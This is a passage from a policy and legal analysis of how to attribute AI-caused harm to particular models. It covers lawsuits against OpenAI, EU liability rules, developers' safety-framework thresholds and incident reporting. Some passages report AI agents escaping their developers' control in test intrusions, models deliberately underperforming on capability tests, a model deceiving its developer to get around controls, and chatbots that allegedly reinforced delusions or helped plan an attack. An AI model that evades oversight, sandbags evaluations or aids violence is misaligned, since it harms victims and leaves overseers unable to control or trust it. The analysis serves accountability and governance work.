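The 200 flags are good evidence that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger, whatever its terms of service said. They are weaker evidence of causation, because the parents must also show that a safer response, such as ending the conversations or alerting someone, would probably have prevented Adam's death. His earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out causation, since a person already at risk can still die because of what a chatbot said. The case had no reported verdict as of early December 2026.

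A lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University also involves an intervening crime. The widow of a man killed there says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment doesn't shield the company (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

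OpenAI's argument is about this particular gunman's plan, but courts often ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable. The conversations could matter a great deal because they would show how much he revealed. A judge considering a request to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so even if the widow defeats the request, she will still have to prove that ChatGPT's answers contributed to the attack.

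*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that negligence and wrongful death claims like these will turn on causation and the facts of each case. California has coordinated many of the suits over OpenAI's GPT-4o model in San Francisco because they raise common questions, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. There were 33 coordinated suits by December 1, 2026 (The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026)). One judge can decide for all of them whether ChatGPT is a product, but each family must still prove that ChatGPT caused the harm in their own case.

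Whether ChatGPT is a product matters because a company can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. OpenAI says these stricter rules don't apply because ChatGPT is a service. Earlier rulings on social media differ, as National Law Review explains. In 2023, one California judge found Facebook to be more like a service, while a federal judge examined whether each disputed feature was a product. Even if the families win this argument, they will still have to prove causation.

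Some early rulings don't address causation, even though their headlines suggest they do. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss a suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself, allegedly after ChatGPT reinforced his delusions. OpenAI had objected because the family had filed another suit in state court, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

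### Suits by state governments

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its ten counts include four for deceptive or unfair trade practices, two for negligence and two for product liability (The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*). The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In September, a federal judge sent the case back to state court without deciding whether the allegations were true (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

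Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The complaints therefore shouldn't be counted as independent findings. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.

States can sometimes avoid proving what caused each person's harm. A claim that a company misled the public depends mainly on what the company said and knew. Another common claim, public nuisance, concerns conduct that endangers a community. In 2017 a California appeals court largely upheld a nuisance ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes. The court did not require proof of whose paint was in which house.

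California used both kinds of claim when it sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face intrusion. The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI has acknowledged its models' role, so whose models were involved is not in dispute. OpenAI was also running the agents itself, so there was no outside criminal to break the chain of legal causation.

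The main dispute is over what OpenAI knew and should have done. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but doesn't claim first-hand knowledge.

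At least one detail in the complaint conflicts with other evidence. The complaint says that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, but OpenAI's technical report attributes the discovery to the company's own alert of July 19.

OpenAI told Boone that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. That would be a weak defence to a negligence claim, because a court can find a whole industry's usual practice unreasonable. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio, although many other tugs had none either.

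None of these suits had produced a reported verdict by early December 2026, and the central allegations remain unproven:

| Suit | What the plaintiffs have yet to prove |
|---|---|
| Raine | ChatGPT's conduct was a substantial factor in Adam's death |
| Florida State University shooting | ChatGPT's help contributed to the attack, and OpenAI had a duty to prevent it |
| Florida and the eight other states | OpenAI misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and the product caused the alleged harms where a claim requires it |
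| California | OpenAI knowingly used inadequate safeguards and misled the public about them |

### When the source is unknown

Courts have occasionally let victims win without proving which defendant caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters negligently fired their shotguns towards a companion, and one shot hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove who had fired it. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one could show that his shot had missed, a rule now called alternative liability.

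The rule could apply to an attack that used two models. Suppose an intruder has two companies' chatbots each write a program to break into the same server. One program works, but the surviving logs don't show which. If both companies were negligent in letting their chatbots write such programs, they are in much the same position as the hunters.

Alternative liability fits badly when investigators have only a short list of possible sources. In Summers v. Tice, the court shifted the burden of proof to two hunters who had both fired towards the victim. Suppose a classifier finds that one of two chatbots wrote a payroll email used in an attack. One of the two companies had nothing to do with the attack, and having a model that could have written the email isn't negligence. The true source may also be missing from the list.

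That last problem arose in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell alleged that DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, gave her cancer years later. About 200 companies had made DES, and she couldn't identify which one had supplied her mother. The California Supreme Court declined to apply the hunters' rule because the real supplier might not be among the few companies she had sued, and it created market-share liability. If the plaintiff sues companies that together supplied a substantial share of the market, each pays in proportion to its own share unless it proves that it couldn't have made the drug that caused the injury.

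The reasoning is that a company's payments will be about right in total, even though the payment in any single case is wrong. Suppose DES injured 1,000 people, each with losses of $1 million, and one company had made 20% of the supply. The company would pay each victim $200,000, or $200 million in total, which is what it would owe if it had caused exactly 200 of the injuries.

With AI models, even the total each company pays could be badly wrong. The companies made DES to the same formula, so their pills carried similar risks. Two chatbots can be equally good at writing emails but differ greatly in what they refuse. Suppose each has half the market, and criminals ask both for fraudulent emails equally often. If one refuses 90% of these requests and the other refuses 10%, the second writes nine out of ten of the emails, yet market-share liability would charge both companies the same amount.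 A court could use each model's share of misuse instead, but the best evidence would be the companies' own records. A company that looked harder for misuse would find more of it, and so could be charged more.

Market-share liability divides damages among manufacturers by their share of sales, but open-weight models have no sales figures, and strangers may have altered the copies. Errors in the division also can't average out across cases when there is a single catastrophe, so a company with 20% of the market would pay a fifth of the loss even if it had contributed nothing. Many US states never adopted market-share liability, and courts have seldom extended it beyond the drug DES.

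The analogy is better when the model is known but its host isn't. If several cloud companies ran identical copies of an open-weight model with similar safeguards, each company's share of the model's use would be a reasonable measure of the risk it created. A victim would still have to show that running the model in that way was negligent or made it a defective product.

### The EU's new product liability rules

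The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet, so the San Francisco dispute over whether AI is a product or a service would largely not arise under it. A victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove negligence.

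The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure:** once a victim has shown that a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets.
- **Presumed defect:** the court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
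- **Presumed causation:** if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that one caused the other.
- **Complex cases:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim may only need to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

Companies can rebut all of these presumptions. The rules would help someone who knows which chatbot they used but can't inspect how it works, but would do much less for someone who doesn't know which model was involved. A victim has to identify a defendant before requesting its evidence. The presumptions link a defect to the damage, but the victim may still have to show whose product it was. A company that never kept logs may also have nothing to disclose.

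If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies can then divide it among themselves. A criminal's part in the harm doesn't reduce what the maker of a defective product owes the victim. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it to others also counts as a manufacturer. The stranger who removed the downloaded model's refusals could count as one, if they were acting commercially and someone could find them.

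The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who shares a model for free would probably qualify. A company that gives away a model's weights to attract paying customers has a weaker claim to the exemption. Some open-weight licences also restrict use too much to count as open source. A business that builds exempt software into its own commercial product can be liable for defects in that software.

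The payroll breach would mostly fall outside the directive even if it happened in the EU next year. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use professionally. The intruder copied the employees' bank details but didn't destroy them. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy, so the employees would have to rely on other laws.

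EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9. If a country is late, victims there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. Courts there would instead apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as possible. The old rules also still cover products already on the market, so parties may dispute whether an updated chatbot is a new product.

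A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered claims based on fault, including those by businesses. The European Commission introduced it in 2022 and, as Kierans and colleagues note, abandoned it in early 2025. The directive would have let courts order providers of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence even before a victim sued, which could have helped identify the right defendant. It would also have let courts presume a link between a company's fault and its AI's output, although the victim would still have had to prove that the output led to the harm. Without the directive, a payroll company in the EU would have to rely mainly on national negligence law and whatever help that law gives with evidence.

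## Triggers that depend on one model's contribution

Courts usually deal with harm after it happens, often years later. Many AI developers have promised in published safety frameworks to add safeguards or stop work when a model becomes too dangerous. METR counted twelve such companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of their frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that require the developer to act. Many of these thresholds depend on how much difference one model makes, which is also what investigators find hardest to establish after an attack.

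### The wording of four frameworks

The wording below comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). For Google DeepMind and Meta, it comes from passages that METR quoted in December 2025.

| Developer | Effect that requires action | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them | No baseline given, but a separate threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023 |
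| OpenAI | The model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | The model gives attackers "uplift" that leads to additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Meta | The model would "uniquely enable" an attack that could end in catastrophe | Implicitly, whatever else the attacker could use |

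The right-hand column matters most when several companies sell similar models. With a fixed baseline such as 2021, a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's model gives the same help, because the rival's model didn't exist then. In the earlier example, five successive models each add 3 percentage points. The fifth adds 15 points when measured against a fixed baseline, but only 3 when measured against the fourth.

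Meta's wording is the most exposed to this problem. If two companies released equally capable models in the same week, neither model would uniquely enable anything, at least on a literal reading. Meta could avoid that result by comparing its model only with tools other than AI. The phrase "uniquely enable" applies only to Meta's highest threshold, at which it would stop development. Its two lower thresholds depend on how much uplift a model provides.

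OpenAI also requires a risk to be "net new" before it tracks the risk closely, meaning that nobody could bring about the same outcome with existing tools. The other four criteria are that the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that a danger has to meet all five before the framework applies. "Net new" is broader than it sounds, because OpenAI counts an outcome as new if AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a different kind of attacker. A novice who broke into a payroll company and searched 3,000 machines in one night might meet this criterion, even though such break-ins are an old crime. The breach would still fall far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars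 in damage.

This wording may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming.

### Anthropic's first policy and its replacement

Anthropic's 2023 framework, the first of these, had the strictest causal wording. It defined a catastrophe as large-scale devastation that was "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". Under that definition, a devastating attack would not have counted if the attacker could have carried it out equally well with another model.

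In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) asked whether the tests in safety frameworks track the risk the frameworks are supposed to control. Two of the six problems Kasirzadeh found concern attribution. Several models that are each below a danger threshold may exceed it together, and a model may contribute to a catastrophe indirectly, through a long chain of events.

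The attack using models A and B, described in the section on contribution, shows the first problem. Suppose a developer must act if its model adds at least 25 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success. Tested alone, A adds 5 points and B adds 10, so neither developer has to act, even though the two models together add 40.

Kasirzadeh suggested building simulators to predict how models interact, but doubted that their results would carry over reliably to the real world.

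The 2023 definition described the harm that Anthropic wanted to prevent, but the triggers were the results of capability tests. Anthropic therefore never had to wait for a catastrophe and then trace it to a model, so the critique is mainly about which dangers those tests would miss.

Anthropic has since dropped the direct-cause definition. In the current version of its policy (3.4, effective July 2026), it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and accepts that the overall risk depends on several developers. This resolves the objection about indirect causes, at least in the policy's wording, but the policy still has no threshold for what attackers could do by combining Claude with another company's model.

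Anthropic also cited other developers' behavior as a reason to promise less. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company originally committed to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In its February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and said of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

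Anthropic still promises to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when it has a clear lead in highly capable models and can't make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The second is when all its competitors with such models can make that case and Anthropic's own safeguards fall short of theirs. Both promises depend on what other companies' models can do and how well those companies protect them.

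Anthropic can also use what it calls a marginal risk analysis to defend a decision to go ahead. This is an argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose. A developer could use the same argument after an attack by pointing out that the attacker had a substitute. Anthropic's policy limits the argument's use and makes it more visible, but doesn't rule it out. The company commits to admitting when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, and its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision in which the argument plays a major role.

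### Triggers based on tests

None of the thresholds in the table requires anyone to trace a harm, and a developer can act on a test before it is certain of the result. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that a new model had reached Critical, the highest level in its framework, for cyberattacks. On the scale used for the payroll breach, that finding was only "possible", which would be far too weak to blame a developer for an attack. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, that the model, Astra, had reached Critical and needed stronger safeguards. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical.

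Weak attribution still undermines these triggers, because developers need to know which models were used in attacks to check that their tests predict real harm. Suppose a test rates model A as dangerous and model B as safe. Over the next year, attackers use A in 20 serious attacks and B in 40. Investigators trace 60% of A's attacks, because A is a hosted model with good records, but only 10% of B's, because B is open-weight. They therefore link 12 attacks to A and four to B. The test seems to have predicted harm correctly, even though attackers used B in twice as many attacks.

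Other ways of checking the tests have also been disappointing. In explaining its February rewrite, Anthropic (2026) described capability levels set in advance as "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it couldn't confidently claim that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. To assess the risk from AI that speeds up AI research, Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed it.

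Anthropic's threshold for AI research also shows how attribution can differ between one model and a whole company. One way to meet the threshold is for AI progress to double and for the doubling to be plausibly "substantially attributable" to automation, rather than to other causes such as more staff or computing power. Establishing this is hard even inside a single company with access to all the records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes much of the unpublished evidence as having "multiple plausible interpretations". According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR nevertheless estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and credited much of the change to AI.

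*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on November 10 that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. In a document dated November 9, it had stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain about this. The two statements are compatible because the trigger that took effect was based on the company's work as a whole. A trigger based only on Mythos 5.2 would not have taken effect.

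Even the broader trigger doesn't measure everything AI contributes. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI, but AI kept it steady. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress, but under a change made in July, Anthropic would not treat the threshold as met, because it wants to detect progress that is likely to keep accelerating.

On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the purpose was to let safety and security measures keep up with development. The company had already clarified in April that it could pause whenever it thought a pause was appropriate, even if its policy didn't require one (Anthropic, 2026).

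### Triggers based on harm

Developers also respond to misuse they discover after release. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, treats chemical, biological and cyber misuse of hosted models as relatively low-stakes, on the grounds that people will probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happens, and the company can then withdraw the model. This safeguard only works if someone connects the early cases to the model.

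Sometimes a provider can make that connection alone. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had blocked several accounts whose use of its models could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). Anthropic could see the conversations and didn't need to wait for an attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents.

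A formal harm-based trigger, such as a promise to suspend any model that contributed materially to a serious incident, would need more than this. Such a promise can fail even if the developer is honest.

The simplest failure is that nobody names the model. Investigators may know that BOSSAI's operator used local models with their refusals removed, but no developer has to respond to a finding about a type of model.

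When several models contribute to an attack, identifying them all may not settle whether a developer's promise to suspend its model applies. Whether GPT-5.6 Sol's small part in the Hugging Face intrusion was "material" depends on how the promise defines the word. If a model must account for at least half the harm, an attack that three models shared equally would not trigger a suspension for any of them. If any contribution is enough, a developer might have to suspend a model because it read ten rows of a dataset.

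If the promise covers only harm that would not have happened without the model, any developer whose model has a close substitute can also avoid the obligation.

Even if a developer accepts responsibility for an altered copy of its open-weight model, it can respond only by withholding the weights of its next model or strengthening that model's safeguards.

Finally, the evidence may come too late to be useful. Anthropic already had newer models when it discovered the January intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, so suspending the old one would have prevented little. Some test-based triggers have the same weakness. One of OpenAI's signs that AI can improve itself is a full generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months, so the sign appears only after months of fast progress. OpenAI therefore pairs it with an earlier sign, an AI agent that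 is better at research than any human scientist.

### A rule that requires three traced incidents

Requiring several incidents seems a sensible way to avoid overreacting to one mistaken finding. Take an invented rule under which a developer must suspend a model once investigators have traced three serious incidents to it in a year. Suppose the model really contributes to five, and investigators have the same chance, p, of tracing each one, independently of the others. The probability that they trace at least three is

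10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

The three terms are the chances of tracing exactly three, exactly four and all five. If p is 20%, they add up to about 6%, so about 94% of the time the rule would miss a model that had passed its limit. If p is 60%, the total is about 68%.

| Model | Real incidents | Chance of tracing each | Chance of suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with good records | 5 | 60% | 68% |
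| Open-weight | 5 | 20% | 6% |
| Open-weight | 10 | 20% | 32% |
| Open-weight | 14 | 20% | 55% |

An open-weight model that contributes to twice as many incidents as the hosted model is less than half as likely to be suspended. Its suspension becomes more likely than not only once it has contributed to 14 real incidents.

The rule also discourages developers from keeping good records. If the hosted model's developer deleted its logs sooner, and the chance of tracing each incident fell from 60% to 20%, its risk of suspension would drop from 68% to 6% even though just as many attacks occurred. A law that required logs could reduce this problem for hosted models, but not for copies that run elsewhere.

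Real incidents aren't independent. One seized server might reveal the model behind all five attacks, and if the server stays hidden, investigators might trace none. In that extreme case, a 20% chance of finding the server means a 20% chance of suspension, compared with 6% when the incidents are independent. For the hosted model, the chance would fall slightly, from 68% to 60%. The gap between the two models would shrink but remain large.

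Mistaken findings can also trigger the rule. Suppose attackers used other companies' models in 50 incidents, and a classifier has a 5% chance of wrongly attributing each one to a particular uninvolved model. The chance of at least three such errors is about 46%, and three are enough to suspend the model even though it contributed to none of the incidents. Requiring stronger proof would prevent many of these errors, but it would also lower the chance of tracing real incidents.

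### The case for judging each model separately

Despite these failures, there are good reasons to make a developer's duties depend on its own model. A developer controls its own training, safeguards and access rules, but has little influence over a competitor's. Suspending a model that played no part in an attack would also hurt its users, perhaps including hospitals, without making another attack less likely.

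Rules that judge all developers together can weaken the incentive to be careful. Suppose ten developers average one serious incident a year each, and a joint rule suspends all their models after any three incidents. If one developer prevents all of its own incidents, the others will still average nine a year in total, so the rule will almost certainly suspend its models anyway. That developer would pay for prevention and then face the same penalty as a careless one. An attacker could also trigger the rule by misusing whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

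Duties tied to one model are also easier to carry out, because its developer knows which system to test, which safeguard to repair and which release to delay. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI could restrict its research model because it knew that model had carried out most of the intrusion. If it had known only that AI was involved, it might have had to choose between restricting all its models or none. Outsiders would also struggle to check whether a developer had kept a promise that didn't name the model it covered.

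These arguments are strongest for tests before release. Each developer can compare its own model with the same fixed baseline, and the result doesn't depend on whether an attacker kept logs. The main gap is harm from combining models, since A and B could each pass a test that they would fail together.

For harm after release, the fairness argument assumes investigators are about equally likely to trace each developer's incidents. If they trace 60% of one company's incidents and 20% of another's, a rule with the same terms for every model will mostly penalise the company with better records. The assumption is more reasonable when developers run their own models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in the tests that led to intrusions. The developer then has the transcripts and can suspend the model, and no outside attacker shares the blame.

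## Rules that still work when attribution is uncertain

Regulators can require developers to act without proof that a particular model contributed to a harm. They can base a duty on what a model can do, on harm from any similar model, or on partial evidence that may grow stronger. They can also presume that a developer's model was involved until the developer uses its logs to show otherwise, or have an independent body collect evidence from every company. All five designs will sometimes burden developers whose models played no part.

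The payroll breach is a good test of all five because investigators can identify the chatbot but not the downloaded model, which probably mattered more. Suppose experts find that three open-weight model families, each from a different developer, could have produced the commands. The commands may instead have come from a model the experts haven't considered.

### Capability alone

Most company frameworks use capability triggers, which need only test results. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) notes that thresholds also play a key role in the EU's AI Act and its code of practice. China could adopt something similar, since *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that company frameworks closely match the prevention and warning phases of the country's emergency response system.

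In the payroll case, this trigger could have had an effect only before March. If tests had shown that the open-weight models could break into networks, their developers would have had to decide whether to release the weights. If all three models had scored below the threshold, the breach would have created no new duty.

A rule triggered by a model's capability burdens developers of capable models that nobody misuses, and it misses harm from weaker systems. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) drew on more than 200 recorded incidents and found that the risk of harm has so far correlated only weakly with capability. Those incidents come from news reports of harm that has already happened, so they are weak evidence about the rare catastrophes that most capability thresholds are meant to prevent.

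A developer can avoid setting off the trigger by testing its model with a poor harness or too few attempts. Models can also deliberately underperform on the tests. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) therefore consider a single capability test insufficient as the basis for a trigger.

### Harm from any similar model

Under a shared trigger, a serious incident creates duties for every developer whose model could have done the same thing. Investigators need to show that AI was involved and roughly how capable it was, but not which model it was. For the payroll breach, they could build a copy of the company's network and run the leading models on it in the same harness. If five of twelve models found and copied the database, the developers of those five would have to act.

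If the intruder used only one model for that step, at least four of the five developers would have to act because of another developer's model. That is acceptable if they must retest their safeguards against this kind of attack, but not if they must suspend their models. A developer could evade the rule by training its model to fail on the copied network, so investigators would need to vary the test.

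Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a cause and assessing their combined harm. The cause can be a shared component, a similar setting, or the same behaviour arising independently in different models. Their proposal would bring such a group to other governments' attention, but wouldn't impose duties on every developer of a similar model. EU financial regulation already combines related computer incidents that occur within a six-month period.

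### Responses that grow with confidence

A graded rule starts with cheap measures and adds costly ones as the evidence improves:

| Grade of the finding | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Possible | Preserve relevant records and help investigators compare models |
| Probable | Watch for similar use and temporarily restrict the riskiest features |
| Established | Repair the safeguards, and suspend the model if that isn't enough |

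The reasoning is a comparison of costs. If a measure costs C and would prevent harm worth B when the model really is involved, it is worthwhile if the probability of involvement, p, satisfies

p > C / B

Suppose restricting a feature costs $2 million and would prevent $10 million of harm if the attribution is correct. The restriction is worthwhile if the probability that the attribution is correct is above 20%. If preserving records costs $5,000 and would prevent $1 million of harm by helping investigators, the threshold is 0.5%. Restricting future downloads of an open-weight model doesn't affect the copies attackers already have, so it may prevent too little harm to be justified even when the attribution is very likely correct.

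The rule must specify which claim the grade applies to. In the payroll breach, the chatbot's contribution and the downloaded model's identity are both graded only "possible". If a developer's duties depend on the weaker grade, all four developers have to preserve records and none has to restrict anything. Those duties seem right until someone finds the rented server, which could identify one of the three open-weight families and clear the other two.

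Gomez and colleagues use a similar scale. Assessors record high, medium or low confidence that AI contributed, and they keep low-confidence cases open while they look for more evidence. In public health, countries already have to notify the World Health Organization of some outbreaks before anyone has confirmed the cause.

A forged watermark could move an innocent developer up the scale, and a responsible one could try to stay at "possible" by keeping poor records. Requiring independent evidence for each higher grade would help with forgery, but poor record-keeping needs a separate remedy.

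### A presumption that logs can rebut

One remedy is to presume that a plausible candidate model was the source unless its developer can show otherwise. The EU's product liability rules similarly presume that a product was defective when a company withholds evidence. Neither California's incident-reporting law nor the EU code includes such a presumption about which model was involved.

This rule gives a hosted model's developer a reason to keep logs rather than delete them, because it needs them to clear itself. But the three open-weight developers in the payroll case have no logs of the intruder's use, so the rule would presume all three responsible even though at least two are innocent.

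Even honest, successful rebuttals can shift suspicion onto whoever can't search. Suppose an email could equally well have come from any of three hosted models or one open-weight model. Each hosted provider searches its logs and finds nothing, and each search had a 90% chance of finding a real match. The probability that the open-weight model wrote the email rises from 25% to

1 / (1 + 3 × 0.1) = 77%

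If an unlisted model was equally likely at the start, the result is only 43%. The presumption would therefore be unfair without good evidence that the list is complete.

A developer could also falsify its logs. Regulators could make that harder by requiring it to deposit a digest of each day's logs with an outsider, who could later detect changes without having seen the contents. The presumption is fairest for hosted services that were legally required to keep logs and failed to.

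### An independent investigation

An independent body could ask every candidate developer for evidence and compare the answers. In the payroll case, it could also run tests that the victim can't, such as the ancestry test that needs the developer's private training records. The three open-weight developers might share those records with a body that kept them confidential, and none would have to judge its own model.

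The body would need a legal power to demand records, and uninvolved companies would have to pay for searches of their own records. Companies could hand over only the records that suit them. METR's researchers at first received only some of OpenAI's transcripts after the Hugging Face intrusion, and they had no power to demand the rest.

In aviation, independent bodies have long investigated accidents to prevent future ones rather than to assign blame. A similar body for AI would find such investigations harder if its findings could lead to the suspension of a company's product, because companies would have more reason to withhold evidence.

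For AI, this design is still mostly a proposal. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies underinvest in joint responses because each bears the cost of preparing while everyone shares the benefit. It recommends that companies exchange their if-then plans in advance, including how they decide to act on a warning, and set up shared protocols and permanent meeting places.

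The five designs work better together. Capability tests suit decisions before release, and a shared trigger can prompt retesting after an attack. For measures against one model, an independent body should grade the strength of the evidence, rather than the victim or the developer.

### What developers must report now

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As enacted, it requires them to report four kinds of critical safety incident:

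- Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* summarises catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve autonomous crime, loss of control or help with weapons of mass destruction. The payroll breach falls far short of this. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody, so it could probably have qualified only under the deception category.

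The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but the AI Act itself requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The code covers more kinds of harm than SB 53 and accepts weaker evidence of causation:

| | SB 53 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Causal link | The model must "materially contribute" to a catastrophe | Direct or indirect, and a reasonably likely link is enough |
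| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

California shortens the deadline to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That report goes to law enforcement, according to the State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The EU code also requires developers to send updates until an incident is resolved and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

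The EU deadlines run from when a developer learns that its model was involved. If the payroll breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the chatbot's developer would have five days to report after learning about the email. The developer of the downloaded model would have nothing to report until someone identified the model. Reporting duties therefore make developers share evidence they already have, but don't establish which model was involved when nobody knows.

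Outsiders will see little of the evidence California collects. The text passed by the California Legislature exempts incident reports from public records requests. State officials may pass the reports to lawmakers, the governor or the federal government, but CalMatters (2025) reports that even those copies may have trade secrets removed. The law calls for annual public summaries from 2027, but their information will be anonymised and aggregated, so a victim won't be able to learn from them whose model was involved.

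### Escalation between countries

Gomez and colleagues' proposal concerns when one country should involve others. Assessors work through eight criteria:

1. Was AI a causal factor?
2. Is the system in scope? (The proposal excludes no domain.)
3. Does the incident require immediate escalation?
4. Is it part of a pattern?
5. Is the harm of a recognised kind, and is it severe?
6. Does containing its spread require other countries?
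7. Will irreversible harm affect other countries?
8. Did a near miss reveal a danger that others may share?

Under these rules, the outcome is escalation, an alert or no action. Three events lead to immediate escalation: a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, someone steals the weights of a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed containment, or a developer can't confirm that it can control or shut down its system. In these cases, waiting for confirmed harm could mean acting too late. The developer may also be unable to see the harm, and victims who see it may not know which model was involved.

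Most of the criteria can be applied without identifying the model. Assessors must establish only that AI was a causal factor, and even low confidence is enough to continue. Identifying the model matters for stolen weights, because someone must judge how dangerous that model is, and for matching incidents that share a technical component. Matching similar behaviour across different models doesn't require identifying them, but it requires reports from several companies, which probably only a central body could collect.

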